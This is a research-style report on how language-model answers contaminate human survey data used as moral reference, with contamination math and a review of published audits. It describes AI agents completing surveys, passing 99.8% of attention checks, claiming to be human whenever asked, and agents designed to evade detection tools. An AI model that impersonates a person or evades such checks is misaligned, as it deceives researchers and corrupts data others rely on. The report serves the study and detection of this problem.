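# Securing Human Value Data Free of Language Model Answers

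## Human reference data and how language models enter it

Researchers judge how well an artificial intelligence system represents human values by asking the system and a group of people the same moral questions and comparing their answers. The people's answers form the human reference. Most of the systems tested are large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting what is likely to come next and are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), benchmarking against people has been the gold standard for this kind of evaluation, but good human judgments are expensive and slow to collect. Researchers often gather them on online platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people take surveys for pay.

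Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone taking such a survey has been able to ask a chatbot for the answer. Data meant to be human may therefore be contaminated, meaning that a language model supplied some of the answers in whole or in part. Contamination is a problem in any survey, but it is worse in research on values, because the contaminated answers come from the same kind of system that the researcher wants to test and shift the human reference data towards that system's answers.

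A researcher can compare human and model moral judgments by asking people to rate how permissible an act is, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely), then giving a model the same text and scale and comparing its answer with the human average. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparison of this type. In one of its stories, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of a place they love. The researchers varied whether the loss was a means to the improvement or a side effect of it, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether Noor acted or merely failed to prevent it. One hundred Prolific participants each judged 16 items, giving 20 ratings per item, and the researchers compared these ratings with repeated answers from GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Both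 people and models found the act less permissible when the harm was a means or was avoidable.

Human references vary in size and age. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a survey of 132 unpaid participants. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) uses the large set of choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on whom to save when someone must die. It calls these choices "ground truth for alignment" but warns that they describe what people prefer, not what a system should do. Ground truth here means a correct record of human judgment, whether or not that judgment is good. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) subtracts the average human rating of each short story from the model's rating, so its findings depend on the quality of that human average. The human ratings come from a study psychologists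 published in 2015, long before ChatGPT. The paper finds that models rate breaches of loyalty less severely than people do, and breaches of care and fairness more severely.

### Three routes of contamination

In an assisted response, a real participant submits an answer after a language model answered the question or materially contributed to the answer. A worker who pastes Noor's story into a chatbot and enters the 5 it suggests has given an assisted response, unlike one who asks only what a "city mandate" is and then picks a number alone. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) use the same criterion in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They linked ChatGPT histories donated by Prolific workers to the records of the studies those workers took, and counted a submission as affected only when ChatGPT's visible output answered or materially contributed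 to a response. They did not count help with polishing an answer the participant had already supplied.

Agentic completion needs no participant after the start. A software agent, which is a language model that controls a web browser, reads the pages, ticks the consent form and fills in the survey. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) name OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the open-source tool Browser-Use as examples. They point out that such agents can briefly hand control back to a human when they meet a test designed to stop bots, and that one person can run agents on many studies at once.

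Absorbed influence is a change in a person's own views that was caused by earlier use of language models and remains when the person answers unaided. Suppose a participant has discussed dozens of dilemmas with a chatbot over a year and now rates Noor's renovation more leniently than before. No chatbot is open during the survey, and the typing and timing look normal. It is disputed whether this is an error in the data or simply what people now think, and a later part of this report covers that dispute.

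These routes largely match the categories in the literature, but the differences affect how to read published rates. Rilla and colleagues divide "LLM Pollution" into partial mediation, full delegation and spillover. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) lists a version of their paper in its references, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026 under a shorter title. Full delegation is agentic completion. Partial mediation is wider than assisted response because it includes translation and help with wording, so a count of partial mediation will exceed a count of assisted responses in the same data. Spillover occurs when people change their behaviour because they suspect that bots are present, carry over habits from earlier use of LLMs, or come to see using an LLM in a study as acceptable. Only the carry-over resembles absorbed influence, and the studies that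 Rilla and colleagues cite for it concern tone, range of ideas and spoken vocabulary, with none measuring moral verdicts.

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) keeps the same three pathways and ranks settings by risk. Text-rich tasks are at the highest risk, cognitive tests in the browser are an emerging weak point, and supervised or identity-vetted settings are at lower risk. A 1-to-7 moral rating is hard to place in this ranking because it involves no writing, which lowers the temptation to seek help but also leaves almost nothing for a detector to examine. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) explains that software for recognising machine-written prose relies on features of style, which multiple-choice answers lack.

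Proposals for keeping the data human differ in which of the routes they could close, even when they work as intended:

| Safeguard | Assisted response | Agentic completion | Absorbed influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted panel (the platform checks and keeps each participant's identity and record) | In part: the platform can drop workers with a bad record | In part: fake accounts cost more | No |
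| Recording of keystrokes, pastes and timing | Yes for typed text, weakly for a clicked rating | In part, until agents imitate human input | No |
| Verified identity or proof of personhood (a credential tying an account to one real, distinct person) | No: a verified person can still ask a chatbot | In part: it limits accounts per person, but the holder can still start an agent | No |
| In-person or proctored collection | Yes | Yes | No |
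| Judgments recorded before 2022 | Yes, by date | Yes, by date | Yes, by date |

Rilla and colleagues are more hopeful about supervised collection, which they list as also reducing spillover, presumably because a participant who sits with an experimenter has less reason to suspect bots. Supervision cannot remove a view that the participant already held. The date of collection is the only entry in the table that helps with absorbed influence.

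### What contamination does to the numbers

The effect of assisted responses and agentic completion follows from a simple model of mixed data. Zhang and colleagues use a version in which a worker reports their own considered answer with some probability and otherwise reports something uninformative, such as a copied LLM answer. Across many workers, the share of answers that come from a model is the contamination rate, ε. The unaided human answers have mean μH and standard deviation (SD) σH, which measures how widely answers spread around their mean. The model's answers have mean μM and SD σM, and the model-human gap is δ = μM − μH.

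The mean of the mixture is (1−ε)μH + εμM, which rearranges to

observed mean = μH + εδ.

So the average moves towards the model by the contamination rate times the gap. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, has two parts. One is the average spread within each group of answers, (1−ε)σH² + εσM². The other comes from the distance between the groups. The human mean lies εδ away from the mixture's mean and the model's mean lies (1−ε)δ away, so this part is (1−ε)(εδ)² + ε((1−ε)δ)², and that simplifies to ε(1−ε)δ². Together:

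observed variance = (1−ε)σH² + εσM² + ε(1−ε)δ².

In an invented example, people rate an act 4.0 on average with an SD of 2.0, and the model's answers average 5.0 with an SD of 0.5. In a survey of 1,000 respondents, chance in who takes part moves the average by about 2.0/√1,000 = 0.063, the standard error.

| Contamination rate | Observed mean | Observed SD | Shift divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
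| 0% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 4.01 | 1.99 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 4.10 | 1.93 | 1.6 |
| 35% | 4.35 | 1.71 | 5.5 |

At 1% contamination, the shift in the mean is smaller than the sampling noise. At 10% it is larger than the noise, and at 35% it is much larger. The narrower spread of answers also lowers the estimated standard error, so a researcher who computed it from the data at 35% would get 0.054 and report the wrong mean with more confidence.

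Contamination causes more error than sampling when ε exceeds σH/(|δ|√n), where n is the number of respondents. With the invented figures, the threshold is 6.3% for 1,000 respondents and 2% for 10,000. It is 45% for 20 ratings per item, the number Fränken and colleagues had. Contamination is therefore seldom the main worry for a single item in a small study. It matters more for averages over many items, because sampling noise shrinks as ratings accumulate, while shifts in the same direction do not cancel. For the same reason, it also matters more when a study buys additional respondents from the same source.

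In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked 374 Prolific participants and several models to rate the same acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The standard deviations of the human ratings ran from about 1 to 3, while those of GPT-4o-mini, over ten repeated queries, were mostly under 0.5. The example's wide human spread and narrow model spread are therefore ordinary, although workers who consult different chatbots with different prompts would vary more than one model asked ten times.

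The gaps were much less uniform. For giving one's coat to someone when it was cold, people averaged 3.09 and GPT-4o-mini 3.04, so copied answers would leave the mean almost unchanged. For closing the lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in, the figures were −2.36 and −3.47. The widest gaps appeared where Schröder and colleagues had changed a word or two of a familiar scenario. People disapproved of a campaign to release "rightfully convicted prisoners" (−1.35, SD 2.93), while GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.81, about as high as the original version with "wrongfully", a gap of 5.16 points. Roughly half the sample rated each wording, so contamination of about 4% would shift the mean for this item by as much as its sampling error, and 26% would turn the average verdict from disapproval to approval. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and newer ones may read the altered wording correctly, so the gap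 has to be measured on the models that participants actually use.

Contamination can widen the spread of answers as well as narrow it, so a researcher cannot take a healthy spread as proof that the data are clean. Rilla and colleagues describe LLM answers as less variable than human ones, and Lin warns that contamination can compress attitudinal extremes. Both hold for the invented example. But under the formula, contamination reduces the variance only when (1−ε)δ² is less than σH² − σM², which fails when the model's answers are far from people's. On the prisoners item, 10% contamination would raise the SD from 2.93 to 3.18.

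Contamination also changes measured alignment. If the contaminating answers resemble those of the model under test, the measured distance between that model and people on each item shrinks from δ to (1−ε)δ. A true gap of 1.0 is measured as 0.90 at 10% contamination and 0.65 at 35%, so the model looks more human than it is. The same data can make a different model look less human than it is. Suppose a second model averages 3.0 on the invented item, exactly as far from people as the first but on the other side. At 10% contamination the first model appears 0.9 points away and the second 1.1, so the ranking favours the model that answers more like the chatbot survey-takers prefer.

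Contamination also inflates the correlations across items that studies report between people and models. Schröder and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between people and GPT-4o-mini on the reworded items, compared with 0.99 on the original items. If the model's average answers varied as much across items as people's did, replacing 10% of the human answers with the model's would raise the correlation from 0.53 to about 0.60, and replacing 35% would raise it to about 0.78. In their data, the model's averages varied more than people's, so the real rise would be larger.

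In experiments that compare two versions of a scenario, the observed effect is likewise (1−ε) times the human effect plus ε times the model's. Sehgal and colleagues quote an earlier simulation in which 10% assistance reduced a treatment effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, which matches the formula if the treatment has no effect on the contaminating answers. Another simulation they quote projected an inflation of 2.3 percentage points at 4.4% assistance, which under the simple mixture model implies a gap of about 52 points between the model and the respondents.

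The mixture model has limits. It treats each answer as wholly human or wholly machine-made, but an assisted participant may read the chatbot's 5, think of their own 3, and enter a 4, which contributes half the shift that copying the 5 would. An agent whose user has told it to play a particular character may answer very differently from the model's default. The formulas also leave out absorbed influence, which can change the human mean μH itself even when the contamination rate is zero.

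For the other two routes, a researcher can solve the formula for the human mean, which is (observed mean − εμM)/(1−ε). Anyone can estimate μM by asking the model, so only ε is unknown. In the invented example, an observed mean of 4.10 implies a human mean of 4.10 if nobody had help, 4.00 at a rate of 10% and 3.62 at 35%. The less precisely the researcher knows ε, the wider this range is. Reporting the range is one form of the "contamination-aware sensitivity analyses" that Lin recommends.

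### The share of workers and the share of submissions

The formulas need ε, a share of answers, but published figures on AI use often measure something else, such as the share of workers who say they have ever used a chatbot on a study. Sehgal and colleagues found that, among 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, 68.4% had received help from it on at least one submission, while 1.00% of the group's 712,930 submissions were affected.

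The two figures are consistent. The workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and someone with a one-in-a-thousand chance of using ChatGPT on any given submission would have about an 83% chance of using it at least once in that many. The "ever" share therefore rises with the length of the record even if habits stay the same. Mistaking it for the contamination rate would be a serious error: the invented mean of 4.0 becomes 4.68 with ε at 68%, but 4.01 with ε at 1%. The "ever" share also depends on who the respondents are. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, whom the researchers did not select for chatbot use, between 11% and 14% reported ever having used AI on a study, depending on how they were asked.

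Even the share of submissions is not quite ε. A submission contains many answers, and 40% of affected submissions involved a single exchange with ChatGPT, so the rate for any one rating question may be lower than the rate for whole submissions. In a study that invites chatbot use, the rate may be far higher than the average across studies. Estimates that Sehgal and colleagues collected from earlier work, mostly on single studies and single types of task, range from 0% to 35%. In the invented survey of 1,000 people, these rates would produce shifts from zero to more than five times the standard error.

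## The case that unsupervised online answers can no longer be trusted

Survey researchers have long treated sensible, consistent answers as evidence that a person gave them. The political scientist Sean Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, argues that this assumption has failed. Earlier studies found that online workers took up chatbots quickly. Westwood adds that a software agent can now complete a whole survey and pass the usual checks. Because the agent's answers err in consistent directions, he argues, a small share of them can produce a false result.

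### Early estimates of chatbot use

The best-known early estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words, and analysed 46 summaries by 44 workers. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed from summaries ChatGPT produced. It labelled 21 of the 46 (46%) as machine-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. Keystroke records gave some support to these labels, as five workers had typed their summaries without pasting anything and the classifier labelled all five as human.

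Because there were so few summaries, the 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate is wide, from 20% to 45%. The researchers also chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. The result is good evidence that workers will use a chatbot to save several minutes of writing, but weak evidence of how often they use one to pick a number from 1 to 7.

A larger study on Prolific followed in July 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 168 workers without mentioning AI, and their classifier put the share of machine-written summaries at 33% to 35%. They then divided 720 other workers into nine groups to test whether requests and technical obstacles would help. Four of the groups show the main result:

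| What workers faced | Machine-written, by classifier | Workers who admitted using ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No request and no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Direct request, with the text shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request, with copying and pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

Asking people not to use AI, with no other measure, cut the share who admitted using it by four-fifths but the classifier's estimate of use by only about an eighth, which is within the margin of error for groups of about 80 people. When the researchers pooled all nine groups, direct requests did reduce use, and a request combined with an obstacle nearly halved it. But a researcher who asks people not to use AI, and afterwards asks whether they did, may greatly underestimate how many did. Among 31 workers who had left near-certain signs of chatbot use, such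 as finishing impossibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of a sample of Prolific participants said they had used language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, puts the sample at around 800 people. Some users may not have admitted it, although the researchers promised that doing so would not affect their eligibility for later studies. But the 34% includes everyone who had ever had such help. Fewer than 10% reported using a language model very frequently, and the most common reason was needing help to express their own thoughts, which need not change the opinion expressed. The share of answers that a model supplied must therefore have been well below 34%. Xu told Zulkey that she did not think AI use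 was widespread enough to require corrections or retractions.

Another high figure, 45%, comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and measures copying and pasting. The November 2025 preprint by Rilla and colleagues describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied text, pasted it or did both on a page with one open-ended question. The preprint reported this as "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". The published version, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), instead describes these as "potential cases" of AI use. Some answers were unmistakably machine-written, with phrases such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But people copy text for other reasons, and in the Prolific summarising study, even among workers who had copied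 text, the classifier labelled only 55% of the summaries as machine-written.

For their main study, Rilla and colleagues blocked pasting and added several bot checks. Attempts to copy or paste fell to 4.7%, and 1.6% of participants followed an instruction in white text that only software would read. A few participants who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers.

All of these studies measured help with writing, not with ratings. The published version of the Prolific study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), predicts that chatbot use will spread to other tasks, including multiple-choice questions, because models are improving and workers earn more when they finish faster. Agents make this prediction more plausible. Workers who use a chatbot decide for each question whether consulting it is worth the effort, and it seldom is for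 a 1-to-7 scale. If they use an agent instead, they hand over the whole survey, which contaminates the ratings as well as the essays.

### What Westwood's agent achieved

Westwood tested such an agent on 20 attention checks from published work, running each 300 times. Attention checks are questions with a known right answer that researchers include to catch people who are not reading. The agent made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also said it was human every time it was asked whether it was a person or a language model. Its other answers were consistent with one another, as a person's would be. For example, reported rent rose with income, and simulated respondents over 65 were much more likely than those under 30 to own their homes.

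These results undermine the standard way of cleaning survey data. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*, a comment from January 2026, explains that researchers designed the existing safeguards to catch inattention and misunderstanding, but language models parse complex instructions reliably. Keeping only the respondents who pass these checks may therefore raise the share of AI agents in the sample. If 5% of respondents are agents, all of them pass, and a fifth of the humans fail, agents make up 6.2% of the sample after the exclusions.

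The 99.8% is the rate at which one agent passed one type of check, though it is sometimes misread as the rate at which agents evade all detection in live panels. To save time, Westwood had the language model answer these tests directly, without entering the answers into a survey page. He demonstrated the complete process on the survey platform Qualtrics, but he did not register the agent with a panel, where it might have faced identity checks, limits on participation or a review of its past record. He also writes that he does not claim such agents dominate online panels.

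Westwood claims that people have a strong motive to use AI agents to answer surveys. He puts the cost of completing a typical survey with an agent at about $0.05, compared with a standard payment of $1.50. Fraud was already common before agents made it this cheap. He cites an estimate by Research Defender, a data-quality company, that 31% of raw survey responses are fraudulent, though not specifically because of AI.

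### How a small share of agents can create a finding

Older bots often clicked at random, and their answers mostly made real effects harder to find. Westwood argues that language models do more damage because their errors are systematic. To show this, he gave his agent two published experiments in political science. In one, respondents read that a country is or is not a democracy, then say whether they would support an American military strike on it. The hypothesis is that people are more willing to attack a non-democracy.

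The agent correctly stated the purpose of this study in more than 84% of trials, and its answers supported the hypothesis much more strongly than people's did. In an earlier study with human respondents, support for a strike was 50% against a non-democracy and 41% against a democracy, a difference of 9 points. In the agent's answers, support was 57% and 23%, a difference of 34 points.

The mixture formula gives the effect on a survey, assuming that agents are equally common among those who read each version. If 10% of respondents clicked at random, the measured difference would shrink from 9 points to 8.1. If 10% were agents like Westwood's, it would grow to 11.5. If people drew no distinction between the two kinds of country but the agents still did, the survey would show a difference of 3.4 points that came entirely from the agents. With 2,000 respondents reading each version, a difference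 of that size would usually be statistically significant.

The size of the distortion varies widely between studies. In Westwood's other experiment, on attitudes to welfare, the agent exaggerated the effect by only 3 points, so 10% contamination would add 0.3 points. Even in the military experiment, 4.4% contamination would add about 1.1 points. Sehgal and colleagues quote a projection of 2.3 points for that rate, about twice as much.

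Westwood interprets the exaggeration as a demand effect, which in research on people means that participants give the answers they think the researcher wants. His design cannot establish this. Both experiments were already in print, so the model may have reproduced a known result. It may also associate democracy with peace more strongly than people do. The measured effect would be wrong in any of these cases, but the explanation matters for prevention. Hiding the hypothesis from respondents would help against a demand effect but would not stop a model from reproducing a published result.

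Systematic error can also change which side appears to have the majority. Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential election, which had an average of 1,599 respondents. He calculated that between 10 and 52 agents instructed to favour one candidate, or 0.6% to 3.3% of the average sample, would have been enough to reverse the lead in a poll. The same can happen unintentionally in surveys about moral dilemmas on which people are closely divided. Suppose that 49% of people would divert a runaway trolley to save five people, even though it would kill another, and that the language models participants use always recommend diverting it. If 2% of the answers came from those models, the survey would show a majority in favour of diverting the trolley.

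### Which way moral judgments would move

Neither of Westwood's experiments used a moral dilemma, and he did not calibrate his agent's answers against a large human sample. But in the comparison of moral foundations described earlier, models judged breaches of care and fairness more severely than people did, and breaches of loyalty less severely. This suggests that contaminated data would make the public look stricter about cruelty and cheating than it is, and more relaxed about betrayal.

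Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared people's written answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with language models' answers to the same kind of question. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, particularly in descriptions of social groups. According to Zulkey, the human answers used more concrete and emotional language, and more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. A reference that contains many model answers would therefore understate hostility, which is a serious fault if the purpose is to learn what people value, including views the researcher wishes they did not hold.

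One of Westwood's results suggests that the same thing happens with ratings. His agent completed a questionnaire on the "need for chaos", an appetite for disorder that researchers have linked to spreading hostile political rumours. Its answers averaged 1.14 on a scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, and it never endorsed two of the items. Westwood had assigned the agent a different age, education, party and home state in each run, and its answers on climate regulation divided along party lines, as a real sample's might. But almost all of these invented people gave similarly low ratings on the chaos items. Westwood attributes this to the model being trained not to endorse socially undesirable behaviour.

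If that explanation is right, contamination would do the most harm in moral surveys where researchers are looking for people who approve of something widely condemned. Giving agents varied backgrounds might reproduce political disagreement, but the small share of respondents who say a cruel act is acceptable would still shrink. Contamination would not always push answers in this direction, however. Westwood reports that a simple change to the agent's instructions removed its aversion to the chaos items.

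The effect of contamination is harder to predict in experiments that compare two versions of a moral story. Language models have probably been trained on many of the classic dilemmas and the results psychologists obtained from them. When a model reproduces the textbook contrast more strongly than people do, contamination exaggerates the human effect, as in the military experiment. But GPT-4o-mini rated the two wordings of Schröder and colleagues' prisoners item about the same, while people disapproved of releasing the rightfully convicted. Contamination by that model would have hidden a real human distinction, much as random clicking does. Westwood is right that the error is systematic, but it does not always favour the researcher's hypothesis, so moral researchers have to measure its direction for each set of items.

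### Evidence from live studies

Westwood's experiments show that an agent can complete a survey, but the evidence on how often this happens in practice is uneven. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that anyone with the link could open. The researchers advertised it on social media and through professional groups in September 2025, and expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them. They could not confirm the origin of each response, but a surge of that size is hard to explain by genuine interest.

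Other warnings have relied on weaker evidence. In February 2026, *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues) raised the concern that bots were also entering online behavioural experiments, where researchers often measure how quickly people respond. In a reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov reanalysed the data, compared them with data from a similar task that people had completed offline, and concluded that unusual response times do not imply bots. He also argued that developing a bot for a single experimental task would not be profitable.

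His first point is a useful warning for moral surveys, because a person who answers unusually fast or slowly may be bored or distracted, but the economic argument applies less well to such surveys. An agent may need specially written software to complete a reaction-time task, whereas Westwood used the same agent, with the same general instructions, for all 139 of his questions. Such an agent can rate the permissibility of an act without anyone developing anything new.

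Westwood and Frederick also replied to Van der Stigchel and colleagues, describing AI contamination of surveys as "real and substantial" in their title. They relied on an audit that identified AI on one platform by typing speed and pasting, according to Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Also in 2026, Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek published a comment in *Nature* on how to stop survey-taking chatbots, which they think threaten to upend social science.

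Zhang, Walatka and colleagues then carried out the broadest audit so far. They gave a survey containing 12 tests for AI to 893 respondents on seven online platforms and 211 people in person. They kept the five tests that almost everyone in the in-person group passed and that commercial AI agents often failed, and counted anyone who failed at least one of them as suspect. By this measure, 2.4% of the in-person group were suspect, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific, 10.8% on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6% on a Qualtrics panel and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk.

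The Mechanical Turk figure is the best support for the view that some online data have become unusable. If the false alarm rate was the same there as in person, and the tests caught every agent, about 40% of the responses came from agents. That estimate may be too high, because a person who looks up an answer or pastes text can also fail. It is also based on only 100 respondents, so chance could have moved the failure rate by about 10 points either way. Its similarity to the 2023 estimate of 33% to 46% is a coincidence, because the earlier study counted machine-written summaries and this one counted failures on any of five tests. Mechanical Turk has not accepted new customers since the end of July 2026.

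The audit also weakens Westwood's claim that current detection methods are obsolete. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues extended the instructions he had written for his agent and gave them to commercial agents. The tests caught these agents every time they worked alone, but caught one product only two-thirds of the time when a person helped it. An agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance evaded them, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The incentive of spending $0.05 to earn $1.50 therefore applies to surveys with ordinary checks, and may disappear where researchers use better tests and keep them secret. Such tests may still miss a person who asks a chatbot for advice and then enters the answer by hand.

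Suspect responses also changed the audit's results on a moral question. At the end of the survey, participants rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys, with higher numbers meaning more ethical. Across the samples, responses that failed the tests averaged 2.47 and those that passed averaged 1.04. The Mechanical Turk average was 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the people tested in person. When the researchers removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from the in-person average.

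A researcher who used the raw Mechanical Turk data as a human reference would have concluded that people are much more tolerant of letting an agent fill in surveys than they are. The example is unusual, though, because anyone who does this has a personal reason to call it acceptable. The higher ratings may reflect the users' own opinion as much as the model's, and answers to a question about loyalty or harm might have shifted less, or in the other direction. The damage also depended heavily on where the researchers recruited. On Prolific, the failure rate of 6.0% was not statistically distinguishable from the 2.4% among people the researchers tested in person.

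## The case that vetted online panels remain usable

Several survey researchers have argued, in reply to Westwood, that it is much harder for an agent to join a vetted panel and keep taking surveys there unnoticed than to complete a single survey. Prolific's low failure rate in the audit fits this argument. Some of these researchers work for Prolific or have advised it, but the best evidence for their argument comes from a team that declares no competing interests.

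### Completing a survey and surviving in a panel

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood conflates three phenomena: people who use a chatbot for some of their answers, agents that complete a survey from a link a person gives them, and agents that operate inside a managed panel without human involvement. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey from a link. A threat to the whole field would require agents inside panels, and nobody in this debate has tested whether they could go undetected there. On Prolific or CloudResearch, an agent would need an account with a credible history, and the platform would compare its device and behaviour with its own past surveys and with those of other participants. Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, makes the same point in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online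 Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, comparing the difference to that between robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault.

Rothschild and colleagues submitted their letter in February 2026 to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had published Westwood's paper. The journal rejected it in May, and they posted it unchanged. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. The letter identifies what Westwood has not demonstrated, but it contains no new data and does not show that a panel would catch his agent.

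The argument is stronger against outsiders who create fake accounts than against a genuine panel member who starts an agent on their own computer, because the member's identity, account history and device are all real. The letter's definition of an agent inside a panel excludes the panel member's case by requiring that no human is involved.

Gordon also argues, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, that survey fraud is profitable only at scale, which platforms prevent by allowing one account per person, rationing studies and permanently banning anyone they catch. These rules should deter a business that wants to run hundreds of accounts. A member who has a language model answer a few dull surveys a week does not need scale, although they do risk losing their account. To catch that person, the platform has to recognise automation while the survey is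 in progress.

### Counting agents across platforms

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, looked for AI agents among 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from 10 platforms. They relied mainly on a tool developed by Prolific that checks for signs of an automated browser. Because the tool does not depend on what the respondent writes, it can check a clicked moral rating as well as an essay. It cannot detect a person who reads a chatbot's answer on a phone and clicks the same number.

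According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses in 12 of the samples and about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and employs two of its authors, but the academic authors told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them.

The reliability of these figures depends on the tool's accuracy. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, describes a test in which five agents each completed a survey 25 times. Four were commercial products, and Prolific's engineers had built the fifth to avoid detection. The tool caught all 125 agent runs and passed all 124 human respondents, who were Prolific participants with the highest approval ratings.

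The tool raised no false alarms among 124 people, but that cannot rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 2.4%. If the tool wrongly flags a share *p* of humans, the chance of seeing no false alarms in a group that size is (1 − *p*)¹²⁴, which is still 5% when *p* is about 2.4%. At that rate, a panel with no agents would produce more flags than Gordon and colleagues found outside Mechanical Turk. Their data cannot distinguish panels with no agents from panels with 1% agents. The Mechanical Turk result is stronger, because even with a false-positive rate of 2.4%, the flags there would imply that about 14% of responses were automated.

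Missed agents matter more than false alarms because they could make the true rate higher than the reported one. By the same calculation, the tool might miss up to 2.4% of runs by agents like the five in the test. But 25 runs of one agent are almost repeats of a single trial, and five designs are very few. A tool that missed 45% of all agent designs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all five.

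Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses scored low on consistency, comprehension and honesty, while chatbots that his team ran through the same survey outperformed people on nearly all measures. Gordon and colleagues infer that the tool had caught old-fashioned scripted bots and that there were hardly any language-model agents to find. That inference is reasonable, but the results would look the same if the tool had caught crude bots and missed more capable agents.

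Westwood objects that outsiders cannot settle the matter by building new agents and running them against the tool, because Prolific has not made it available to external researchers. He also points to the company's financial stake in the result. Researchers can switch the tool on in their own Prolific studies, but they cannot calculate its errors because they do not know for certain which respondents are human. Prolific's guarantee does not help, because under the terms in *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* the company compensates researchers for submissions that the same tool has flagged. Gordon has publicly invited Westwood to test his agent against Prolific's checks. Westwood declined to collaborate on the platform study and has not released his code.

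CloudResearch reports that in a larger test its system caught all of the more than 500 agent completions and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of a similar number of people, but it too was testing its own product. In a conference presentation, CloudResearch outlines a better design in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would assign the identifiers, developers would submit agents, and the detection systems would have no information about which respondents were human. Such a blind test would answer much of Westwood's objection.

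Other studies have found higher rates because they counted more kinds of behaviour. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, with about 50 people in each group. They looked for participants who pasted repeatedly or admitted using a chatbot.

| Study | What counted as suspect | Outside Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk |
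|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Signs of automation | 1% or less on every platform | 11–16% |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues | Failing at least one of five AI tests | 6.0% on Prolific | 41.0% |
| Xu and Malkin | Repeated pasting, or admitting AI use | 8% on Prolific | 83.7% |

People who consult chatbots seem to be more common than agents on both platforms, though the samples and dates differ. A high approval rating also gives little protection. Xu and Malkin accepted only workers with approval rates above 98% and still flagged more than four-fifths of those on Mechanical Turk.

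### Chatbot use observed directly

Sehgal and colleagues avoided most of these problems because they could read the conversations, which 408 weekly ChatGPT users had donated to an earlier study. They found that workers had messaged ChatGPT between starting and finishing a study in 12,564 (1.76%) of the 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially added to an answer in those exchanges.

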